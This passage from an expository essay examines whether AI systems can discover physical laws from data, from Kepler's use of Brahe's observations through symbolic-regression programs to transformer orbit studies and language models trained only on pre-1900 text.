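Urbain Le Verrier faced this choice twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he kept Newton's law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. To explain Mercury's orbit, he also proposed unseen matter, closer to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but this time Newton's law was wrong. Astronomers now face a similar choice over galaxies, whose outer stars orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. Most favour unseen dark matter, and a minority favour a change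 to the law.

New observations can settle disputes like these, but they can't decide between theories that predict all the same observations. Newton believed in absolute space, which is always at rest. His laws predict the same observations whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in that space or moving through it in a straight line at constant speed, so if the laws hold, no observation could measure that speed. Physicists later dropped the idea of absolute rest and lost no predictions by doing so. An observer who can't decide between such theories may not be missing anything useful.

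The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the more serious rivals are the ones nobody has thought of. He argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they knew of while missing alternatives that fitted the evidence just as well and were later accepted. General relativity, for example, would have fitted the astronomical data about as well as Newton's gravity for more than 150 years, but nobody had conceived it.

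Greater intelligence should help more with the problem of unconceived alternatives than with the others in this section. Solomonoff induction covers every computable theory, and a superintelligence would presumably think of many theories that we have missed. But this might also make it less certain, because it would have to divide its confidence among more theories.

### Why watching was enough for Kepler

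Despite these results, people can find laws without doing experiments, as astronomy shows. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about two decades measuring the positions of stars and planets from the island of Hven. He had no telescope, but his large instruments were accurate to about two arcminutes at their best. Johannes Kepler joined him in Prague in 1600 and used his records of Mars after Brahe died the following year.

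Kepler first tried a circular orbit with the Sun away from its centre. He assumed that Mars would appear to move at a steady rate when seen from a point on the other side of the centre. After about 70 rounds of calculation, this model matched the direction of Mars to within about two arcminutes on the dates he used, when Mars was opposite the Sun in the sky. But it put Mars at the wrong distances. When Kepler moved the centre of the circle to correct them, the directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He refused to blame Brahe's instruments, and wrote that those 8 minutes had shown the way to a reform of all astronomy. In 1609 he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.

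The formula that gave about $5\times10^{-12}$ bits per webcam clip shows why Brahe's accuracy mattered. If his errors were typically two arcminutes, a single observation at the point of greatest misfit provided

$$\frac{8^2}{2\times2^2\times\ln 2} \approx 11.5\text{ bits}$$

against the circle. With errors of 10 arcminutes, which is roughly what ancient astronomers could achieve, it would have provided less than half a bit.

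The solar system also provided some of the controlled conditions of a laboratory. Planets meet almost no air resistance, and because the Sun has more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, each planet moves almost as if the others weren't there. Kepler also found a way to hold the position of Mars fixed. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different point in its own. By comparing observations made 687 days apart, Kepler could use the two viewpoints to work out distances, as a surveyor does with a distant tower.

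The planets also cover a wide range of distances, with Saturn about 25 times as far from the Sun as Mercury. In 1619 Kepler published a rule connecting them: the square of a planet's orbital period $T$ is proportional to the cube of its distance $r$ from the Sun. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the Sun is $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. Substituting Kepler's rule, with $k$ as the constant of proportionality, gives

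$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{k r^3} = \frac{4\pi^2}{k r^2}$$

which is an inverse-square law. Newton could check that it also held near the Earth. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so it should accelerate at $g/60^2$, or 0.0027 m/s². Its distance and period give the same figure. A video of an apple lacks this second distance, and adding one reliable measurement of the Moon would be worth more than billions of extra clips.

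Kepler's success also took much more than finding patterns in a table of numbers. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) classifies his laws as formulas that fitted the data without the principles to explain it, though it notes that he saw his work as "celestial physics" and was looking for causes. Newton explained the laws 78 years after Kepler published the elliptical orbit, by combining the planetary data with ideas about force and motion that Galileo and others had developed partly through experiments.

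### How far simplicity can break ties

Brahe's observations didn't even establish that the Earth moves. In his own system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and every planet appears in the same direction as it does in Copernicus's system. Kepler preferred a moving Earth because he thought the Sun caused the planets' motion, and it was simpler to treat the Earth as another planet. In 1729 James Bradley reported that the stars appear to shift by up to about 20 arcseconds over the year because the Earth is moving. Kepler's reasons had led him to the right answer more than a century before this direct evidence, as Yudkowsky would expect of a good reasoner.

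Kepler's preference for simplicity had also misled him. In 1596 he proposed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between the orbits of the six known planets, which neatly explained why there were exactly six. William Herschel discovered a seventh in 1781. A circle is also simpler than an ellipse, which takes an extra number to describe, and only Brahe's data could rule out circular orbits. When a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong theory, later observations can correct the error if the rival theories make different predictions.

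No observation can correct the prior when rival hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Suppose one of Manchak's chains takes 100 more bits to describe than the ordinary universe it imitates, because its description must include instructions for cutting and joining. The prior then favours the ordinary universe by $2^{100}$ to 1. Most people want this answer, but *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) commends Norton's sceptical conclusion that we don't know how to justify it.

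The simplicity prior doesn't help with the two lamps, because "B copies A" and "A copies B" are equally long. It does even worse with Emadi's $2^{100}$ circuits. Nearly all of them take about 100 bits to describe, while the circuit with every possible link and the circuit with none take only a few. A reasoner that relied on simplicity would be almost certain, before doing any experiments, that the circuit was one of these regular ones. If somebody had wired the switches at random, the reasoner would almost certainly be wrong.

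Choosing the simplest of the laws that fit the observations equally well is therefore reliable only in fields where the true laws tend to be simple. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that physics has often been such a field because of the separation of scales, which lets physicists describe one scale at a time with only a few numbers. Decoupling, which makes the deepest laws hard to infer from observations at everyday energies, may thus have helped Kepler and Newton find the shallower ones. Shalyt and colleagues warn that the scales often can't be separated in the behaviour of electrons in matter, or in much of chemistry and biology, so there may be no simple law to find in those fields.

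## Machines that learn laws of motion from recorded data

Kepler spent more than twenty years looking for patterns in the solar system before he found his rule connecting the planets' periods and distances. In the late 1970s Pat Langley, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program called BACON that could find the same rule in three steps. If two columns of numbers rise together, BACON calculates their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it calculates their product. If a column stays constant, it reports a law. Here is the search for three planets, with the distance $D$ measured in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and the period $P$ in years:

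| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so the program computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies these two terms. Their product, $D^3/P^2$, is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

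BACON needed only a few numbers because Langley had given it the relevant ones. Nobody had told Kepler that a planet's period depends on its distance from the Sun and not on its size or brightness. For every later system, too, it matters how much of the discovery people had already made when they prepared the data.

### Searching for formulas

BACON was an early example of symbolic regression, the automated search for a formula that fits data. Many later programs imitate evolution. They start with random formulas, keep those that fit best, change some terms or swap pieces between two formulas, and repeat many thousands of times. They also penalise long formulas, because a formula with enough terms can fit the noise in any recording.

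In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University applied this method to measurements of real pendulums and of weights sliding on an air track between springs. They wanted the program to find conserved quantities such as energy. But countless useless formulas also stay constant, such as the number 7, or $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$. Their solution was to test how a formula's parts change together. If $f(x, v)$ stays constant while a weight's position $x$ and velocity $v$ change, then

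$$\frac{dv}{dx} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial x}{\partial f/\partial v}$$

The program compared the right-hand side with the ratio it measured in the data. The formula for energy passes this test, but the number 7 fails because it gives zero divided by zero.

The hardest device was a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which moves chaotically. The program took 30 to 40 hours to find its energy law, or seven to eight hours if it started with pieces of the laws it had already found for simpler devices. Schmidt and Lipson supplied no physics, but they chose the variables, which determined the kind of law the program found. Given only positions, it found equations for the shape of the path. It found energy laws when they added velocities, and equations of motion when they added accelerations.

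AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT published in 2020, searches more efficiently by simplifying the problem first. Newton's law of gravity, for example, has nine inputs when written with two masses, six coordinates and $G$. Requiring the units to match reduces these to six. The program then trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula and tests the network for regularities. If adding the same amount to both $x$ coordinates never changes the output, only the difference between them matters, so the program can replace two inputs with one. It repeats such steps until the remaining problem is small enough to search directly. In a test on 100 formulas from Feynman's lectures on physics, AI Feynman found all 100, while the best commercial program found 71.

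Like Bouton's rule for Nim, this method works by exploiting structure. But Udrescu and Tegmark's data were much more helpful than a recording. Each formula came with a table in which every input varied independently over a wide range, as if an experimenter could change a planet's mass without changing its distance. They also gave the program the units of each column, which contain a lot of information about the physics.

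SINDy, a popular method that Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, finds equations of motion from measured data. The user lists terms that might appear in the equation, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$, and the program looks for the fewest terms that reproduce the measured rates of change. It can find how position, velocity and acceleration are related, but the user must already know that these are the quantities to relate.

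### Starting from pictures

Udrescu and Tegmark later removed part of this help by giving a program only simulated video of a single object moving over a still background. The program had to find its own coordinates. It trained a neural network to compress each frame into a few numbers that changed as simply as possible over time, then used symbolic regression to look for an equation in those numbers. The method recovered ordinary horizontal and vertical coordinates and the equation of motion, even when the researchers had warped the whole picture.

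Of the work described here, this comes closest to Yudkowsky's webcam example, and it supports part of his claim. A program with no physics built in can work out from pixels that an object is moving through space and how fast it accelerates. In the clips with gravity, though, the law to find was constant acceleration, because the simulation contained no other kind of gravity. The program also had far more than three frames to work from, the clips showed only one moving object, and the program was instructed to prefer simple motion.

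In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University took up the more basic question of how many variables a system has, using video. They trained a neural network to compress the current frames through a narrow layer and predict the next ones, then measured how many independent directions the values in that layer varied in. The method gave about 4.7 for a double pendulum. The correct number is four, an angle and a rate of turning for each arm. It also gave eight for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but the correct numbers for those are unknown.

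When the researchers made the network describe the pendulum with exactly four numbers, it could still predict the motion. Two of the numbers roughly corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds and energies but couldn't identify them, and the network didn't produce a law that anyone could read.

Chen now works at Duke University, where his group has developed a program that does produce equations. Dziennik.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja odkrywa proste prawa rządzące złożonym światem* says the program takes data on how a system changes over time, sometimes with hundreds or thousands of variables, and reduces those variables to a few that follow simple rules. The researchers supply the form of the rules by having the program look for new variables whose equations are linear.

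### Newton's gravity from the solar system

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from 30 years of the movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They used a graph neural network, which calculates something for every pair of objects and adds up the results. Here it calculated a force for each pair. They trained it until the total force on each body gave the right acceleration, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the force. The best formula was $Gm_1m_2/r^2$. Nobody had told the network the masses, which it inferred along the way. (Orbits reveal only the product of $G$ and each mass, which is why Cavendish's experiment was still needed to weigh the Earth.)

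This is impressive, but Lemos and colleagues had built a great deal into the network:

- Bodies affect one another in pairs, and the forces add up.
- Acceleration is force divided by mass, which is Newton's second law.
- The two bodies in a pair exert equal and opposite forces, which is his third law.
- The law is the same everywhere and in every direction.
- One unknown number per body, its mass, is enough to describe how it behaves.

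The machine still had to find how the force depends on distance and the two masses. The positions it was given were also cleaner than an astronomer's direct observations. NASA calculates them in three dimensions by fitting a model of the solar system, which already includes gravity, to measurements from telescopes, radar and spacecraft. Newton had his laws of motion before he finished his theory of gravity, so the machine's task resembled his last step more than the whole discovery.

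Physicists at Emory University used a similar approach to discover something new about dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing charged particles of dust. UNIAN's *ИИ помог ученым открыть новые физические законы, связанные с четвертым состоянием вещества* explains that they swept a sheet of laser light through a vacuum chamber, filmed it with a high-speed camera, and reconstructed the three-dimensional paths of dozens of plastic particles. A neural network designed for the purpose then learned the forces from these paths. SciTechDaily's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in the Fourth State of Matter* quotes the researchers as saying they can describe the forces with more than 99% accuracy, and that the results correct some common theoretical assumptions. One was that a particle's charge is proportional to its size. Larger particles do carry more charge, but the relationship also depends on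 the plasma's density and temperature.

The forces between particles in a dusty plasma aren't equal and opposite, because each particle disturbs the surrounding gas, which then pushes on neighbouring particles. Building Newton's third law into the network for the solar system made the law of force easier to find, but a network with the same assumption would have got the forces in dusty plasma wrong.

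AI-Newton, which physicists at Peking University announced in 2025, starts with fewer concepts. It received noisy simulated data from 46 experiments with balls, springs and slopes, and defined its own quantities. When a combination of measurements stayed constant in one experiment, the program named it and tried it in others. It built up about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. People still supplied position and time, the list of objects in each experiment, and the language for its formulas. They also designed the experiments, many of which isolated a single effect. AI-Newton is therefore better evidence that a machine can invent concepts than that it can invent them from passive recordings.

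### Good predictions and five wrong laws

Shalyt and colleagues observe that AI has developed in the opposite order to physics. Physicists first predicted eclipses from their cycles, then found formulas like Kepler's, and then developed theories like Newton's. Well-known early AI systems produced formulas, but the most successful recent ones predict without any. Shalyt and colleagues compare these recent systems to Mayan calendars. They attribute the change to incentives, since accurate predictions are useful immediately. The change also raises the question of whether a network that predicts well enough will come to contain the law anyway.

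In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system was recorded as a sequence of 1,000 positions of planets and their sun, either a week or six months apart. The transformer learned to predict the next position, as a language model learns to predict the next word. It had 109 million adjustable numbers and no physics built in.

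The transformer predicted positions very accurately, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what the transformer had learned by training it further on small new tasks. A learner has to make assumptions to generalise from a few examples, and these assumptions, called its inductive bias, show in how it extrapolates. Under Newton's mechanics, what happens next depends only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities. If the transformer had organised its knowledge around them, it should have given similar answers for solar systems in similar states. It often gave different ones, and it gave similar answers for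 systems in very different states.

In another test, they trained the transformer to output the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different laws. Two of them were

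$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five didn't include distance. When the researchers trained a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. Newton's formula for the force includes this mass, but the mass cancels out of the planet's own motion, so an orbit contains almost no information about it. The missing mass can't explain the whole failure, though, because a model without it could still have learned that the force on a planet quadruples when its distance from the sun halves.

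A test with the board game Othello suggests what the transformer might have learned instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves until about 90% or more of the moves they chose were legal. When asked to reconstruct the board, a model often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model had kept enough information about the game to predict which moves could come next, which was all it had been trained to do.

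*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that cites *Nature*, dates the orbit result to July 2026. The year is probably a mistake, because the study it describes matches the one that Vafa and colleagues published in July 2025. The article also reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, doubts that today's models can infer general laws from sparse data. The transformer in his own experiment, however, received about ten billion positions from orbits of many shapes and sizes, far more data than is needed to identify Newton's law.

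### Kepler or Newton

Two replies in 2026 argued that the fault lay in how the researchers had set up the transformer or tested it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, begin with how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than two random words, and it had to learn from examples which bins were close together. It learned this badly, and when Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found a circular orbit represented as four fuzzy clouds.

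The bins were also coarse. They covered 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so each was about two million kilometres wide. An acceleration shows up in three successive positions as $x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1$, just as it did for the falling apple. For the Earth at weekly intervals, this comes to

$$a\,\Delta t^2 \approx 0.0145 \text{ Earth–Sun distances}$$

which is almost exactly the width of one bin. Rounding to the nearest bin therefore produces an error of about 70% in an acceleration calculated from three positions, and for Jupiter the error is about 27 times worse. The transformer could predict well only by combining many positions, which favours fitting a curve to the whole orbit over calculating a force.

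Liu and colleagues made three changes and tested them on simpler simulated orbits. First, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so the second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct its own mistakes. With both changes, the network predicted better than the version with bins, but it still didn't represent the force precisely.

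The third change limited how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues tested the network with a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of its internal numbers reproduces a given physical quantity. When the network could use 100 past positions, the probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the figures were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

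The reason is visible in the formula for acceleration. Rearranged to predict the next position, it says

$$x_3 \approx 2x_2 - x_1 + a\,\Delta t^2$$

A network given only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to calculate the acceleration from the planet's position. The result therefore shows that a network forced to use Newton's variables calculates Newton's force, which is less surprising than a network discovering the law unprompted. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics requires two. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, two positions wouldn't have been enough, because a planet at the same place would accelerate at different rates around different suns.

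The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, because averaging over a long history reduces the effect of noise. Training that rewarded only prediction would therefore have favored the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues admit that their probes work only if somebody already knows what to look for, and that the network never outputs an equation. They suggest that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training, but this is still speculation.

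Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network by training it further. Further training changes the network, so a failure afterwards might show that the training erased the physics. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the transformer unchanged and read the force from it with a linear probe. On 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in training, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the further training that Vafa and colleagues had used, the correlation was 0.05. A probe applied directly to the raw positions reached 0.45, so the transformer must have done a good part of the computation.

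The likely cause they found was that every star in the data for the further training had the same mass. The network could do well on this data without tracking everything it had learned before, and its representations of speed and distance faded while its representation of mass survived.

Further training can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tried both methods on networks that had been trained to predict a simulated supernova but did so badly. The linear probe correctly found almost no trace of the gas's energy. Full further training produced a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned the new task from scratch during that training.

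This reply weakens the conclusion that the transformer contained nothing like Newton's force, but it doesn't show that the transformer had found Newton's law. The probe's readings were wrong by about 25% on average, and the formula that symbolic regression extracted from them was an inverse-square term plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass. A network that encodes the ellipse and the planet's position on it also contains most of the information needed to calculate the force, as the Keplerian network's score of 0.9 suggests. As Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, a probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. People had to supply the idea of force in all of these tests, including the successful ones.

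### Video models

Companies now train networks on enormous amounts of video, which contains far more physics than lists of planetary positions. In 2024 researchers at ByteDance tested how well such networks generalise by training video generators on simple simulated films of balls that rolled, collided and fell. The generators were almost perfect when the test films resembled the training films, but failed outside that range. If the training films contained only slow and fast balls, a generator given a ball moving at medium speed tended to speed it up or slow it down. If all the balls in training had been one colour and all the squares another, a square in the balls' colour would turn into a ball. The researchers concluded that the generators were imitating the most similar training examples.

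In January 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues published Physics-IQ, a test in which a video generator continues footage of real events, such as one object knocking over another. They scaled the score so that the match between two real recordings of the same event counts as 100%. The best generator scored about 30%, and how realistic a generator's videos looked had little relation to how accurate their physics was. Newer generators are much better, so the score is weak evidence of what is possible today. The ByteDance result is more informative, because the failures in that study didn't come from a shortage of data or from difficult scenes.

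A network can do better if it predicts a compressed description of the missing parts of a video rather than every pixel, as Meta's V-JEPA does. In 2025 Meta's researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one of which was impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. They could pick out the impossible one 98% of the time on a standard test by measuring which video V-JEPA predicted worse. On a harder test that Meta released a few months later, the models Meta tried scored close to chance, while people were almost perfect. Even the 98% result only concerns physics that infants understand, such as the fact that things continue to exist when nobody can see them, which is still far from knowing an equation of motion.

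### What a good assumption is worth

A network may predict recorded motion well and still be unable to tell which of two laws produced it, even with more footage of the same kind. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a perfect circle. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens as the square of the distance. Under the other, it grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. If the two pulls are equally strong at the circle's radius, they produce exactly the same motion. Releasing the object from rest at twice the radius distinguishes the laws, because its initial acceleration is eight times greater under the second. With fairly noisy measurements, the chance of choosing the wrong law is about 25% after one such release and 0.3% after 16, but it never falls below 50% with circular orbits alone.

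The planets escape this problem because their orbits are ellipses of different sizes. For them the law is in the data, and the difficulty is extracting it. Yuan and Liu also calculated how expensive that is for a learner that assumes almost nothing. Suppose it knows only that the law has no sudden jumps, and that it can start a system in any state and take noisy readings of the state afterwards. If the law depends on $d$ quantities, halving the typical error in the learned law multiplies the cost of the data in the worst case by

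$$2^{\,d+4}$$

An object moving in a plane has two coordinates and two velocities, so $d$ is 4, and a learner that doesn't know the form of the law needs 256 times as much data to halve its error. A learner that knows the form and has only one number left to find needs four times as much. Reducing the error by a factor of about a thousand takes ten halvings, which requires about $10^{24}$ times the original amount of data for the first learner and about a million times for the second.

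This is why these machines have easily predicted motion along familiar paths but have produced the law only when somebody supplied the right variables or restrictions. In most of the successes, people who already knew the answer chose them. A program could make that choice instead. It could train networks that look back 2, 3 or 100 steps, and keep the one that gives the shortest overall description of the data rather than the one with the smallest error. With accurate enough data, a single force law would give a shorter description than a separate ellipse for every planet. AI-Newton already makes some choices of this sort. But the program would need a reason to include the right restriction among those it tries, and a sensible restriction can easily be wrong. In dusty plasma, for example, it would be wrong to require equal and opposite forces.

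## Language models trained only on texts from before a discovery

Most machines that found laws of motion relied on variables and assumptions chosen by people who already knew the answer. A fairer test would give a machine everything physicists knew by some date and see whether it makes the next major discovery. Language models make this possible in principle, because an experimenter can train one only on text written before that date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

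At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a model with "a knowledge cut off at 1911" could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*). He would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all human cognitive abilities. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, he expected AGI in five to eight years and said current models don't generate scientific hypotheses of this quality. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes a later version of the test, in which a model with a 1901 cutoff would have to come up with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

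Elon Musk objected that this "Einstein test" defines superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional. It is a strange test of general human ability, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. But a machine that passed would only have matched one of the best humans at one task.

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld worked out a detailed protocol for testing whether an AI system can make a historical breakthrough on its own. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough that the system hasn't seen and assembles everything people knew before it. The testers tell the system what problems scientists faced at the time, while trying not to draw attention to the facts that turned out to matter. The system can also ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that scientists of the period could have done.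 If an experiment wasn't possible then, the system can propose another approach, which the testers have to carry out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better, so listing the right equations among a million others isn't enough.

### What each cutoff gives away

The cutoff date of the training texts determines how much of the discovery is left to make. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, and had used the principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry in 1908, and mathematicians knew how to calculate with curved spaces. The training texts of a model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore include Einstein's insight about free fall, which he called the happiest thought of his life, but the model would still have to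 connect gravity with curvature and find the field equations, which took Einstein four more years.

A model with a 1901 cutoff would face an earlier conflict, between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations. In Newton's mechanics velocities add up, so someone moving towards a lamp should meet its light at a higher speed. But Maxwell's equations contain only one speed of light. Einstein resolved the conflict by giving up the assumption that time is the same for everyone. The essay on 虎嗅网 argues that no language model could do this, even if it were trained on every physics text from before 1901. According to the essay, the model would learn from those texts what counts as reasonable and keep looking for a solution within the old framework.

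But some of the old texts questioned absolute time. Ernst Mach attacked it in 1883, and in 1898 Henri Poincaré asked what it means for two distant events to happen at the same moment. A model could learn to doubt absolute time by reading Mach and Poincaré. The essay argues more convincingly that a model could generate many hypotheses but would struggle to tell which strange one deserves years of work.

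Both versions of the test give the model human theories and the results of careful experiments. For example, the texts would include Eötvös's comparison of gravitational and inertial mass, which was far more precise than any measurement possible with a webcam. Passing the Einstein test would therefore show that a machine can work out a deep law from what physicists had already found, but not that raw observation is enough.

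### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, released an early attempt in April 2026. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether the model could come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, so he described observations such as the photoelectric effect and asked it to explain them.

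In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light carries energy in separate units, or quanta, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency $\nu$. If an electron needs energy $W$ to escape, the most it can have left is

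$$K_{\max} = h\nu - W$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. For potassium, $W$ is about 2.3 electronvolts. A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1, so it can release an electron, but one of deep red light carries about 1.8, so red light releases none, however bright it is.

According to 张, Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This sounds close to Einstein's idea, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency that makes his idea testable. The model may also have been repeating something it had read. Christiaan Huygens described light as a series of irregular pulses in 1690, and Isaac Newton thought it was made of particles.

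Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating elevator, and the model came close to the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. But choosing to think about the elevator was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Benrimoh and his colleagues warn against this kind of hint.

The model failed in most cases. 张 says the model could produce plausible language about physics, but was usually imitating phrases from old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. A reader who knows the right answer can also easily find near misses. If 1% of a model's answers resembled a later theory by chance, a reader who went through 200 answers would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that did.

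### Talkie and the leaking future

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Relativity and the main ideas of quantum mechanics were in print by then, so Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could discover them independently. Its makers hoped to see whether it could anticipate later science.

Later text is hard to keep out of the training data, because libraries give some documents the wrong date and a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. BestHub's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* reports that the model named Roosevelt when asked about 1936. That could have been a good guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. But 张 says the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, which is much harder to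 explain as luck.

Levine and his colleagues wrote a filter that looks for words and phrases too modern for a document's supposed date, but it misses some. Even an excellent filter might not be good enough. If one token in a million of Hla's training text came from after 1900, the model would have been trained on 22,000 such tokens, or about 40 pages, which is enough for a popular account of relativity.

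Modern knowledge can also enter a model after its main training, when developers teach it to answer questions. Talkie's developers took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letters, recipes and encyclopedias to avoid modern dialogue. But they also had one of Anthropic's Claude models talk to Talkie and another grade its replies. According to BestHub, Talkie's average grade rose from 2 to 3.4 out of 5. A grader trained on modern texts could favor answers that fit modern physics, and thousands of grades could teach a model something about the theories it is supposed to find for itself.

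### Why a failure shows so little

If later text leaks into the training data, a model's success is suspect, but failure is also hard to interpret because these models are small and were trained on little text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 700 times as many as Hla was trained on. A 2022 DeepMind study found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, which would be 66 billion tokens for a model of Hla's size.

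The text is also of poor quality. Levine and his colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of scanning software did about 30% as well as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The damage is probably worst in physics, because software that misreads words will also misread equations.

Suppose that large language models could pass the Einstein test, but that one as small as Machina Mirabilis would still fail 99% of the time. If no language model could ever pass, it would fail every time. Its failure then provides only

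$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.015 \text{ bits}$$

of evidence that language models can't make such discoveries, or about one seventieth of a coin toss. A useful control would be to train a model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, with some well-known result removed. If that model couldn't solve ordinary physics problems, nobody should expect its Victorian counterpart to find relativity.

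The shortage of text from before 1911 is hard to fix, because nobody can write more of it, and a modern model's imitations would bring in modern ideas. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who wanted AI to be like "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed", proposed instead testing models on a discovery too recent for them to have read about. Researchers could run that test on a full-sized modern model. But discoveries on the scale of relativity are rare, so there may not be a suitable one.

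### Could a machine have known that Newton was wrong?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models lack a necessary kind of reasoning, however much they read. He uses a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans:

- *Deduction* applies a rule. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so they are white.
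- *Induction* generalises from cases. These beans came from the bag and are white, so perhaps all the beans in it are.
- *Abduction* proposes an explanation. All the beans in the bag are white, and so are these beans on the table, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Zahavy also counts the invention of a new rule as abduction if it explains something surprising. He argues that language models are good at induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but can't come up with a new physical principle. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that they can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a diagnosis. Inventing an explanation that nobody has put into words is harder.

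Zahavy's main evidence is that Newton's theory of gravity gave a learner no error signal. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, and the 43 arcseconds of its motion that the theory doesn't explain are less than a ten-millionth of the angle it covers in that time. A machine that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Zahavy adds that it might have removed the remaining error by inventing an unseen planet, as astronomers did, without considering curved space.

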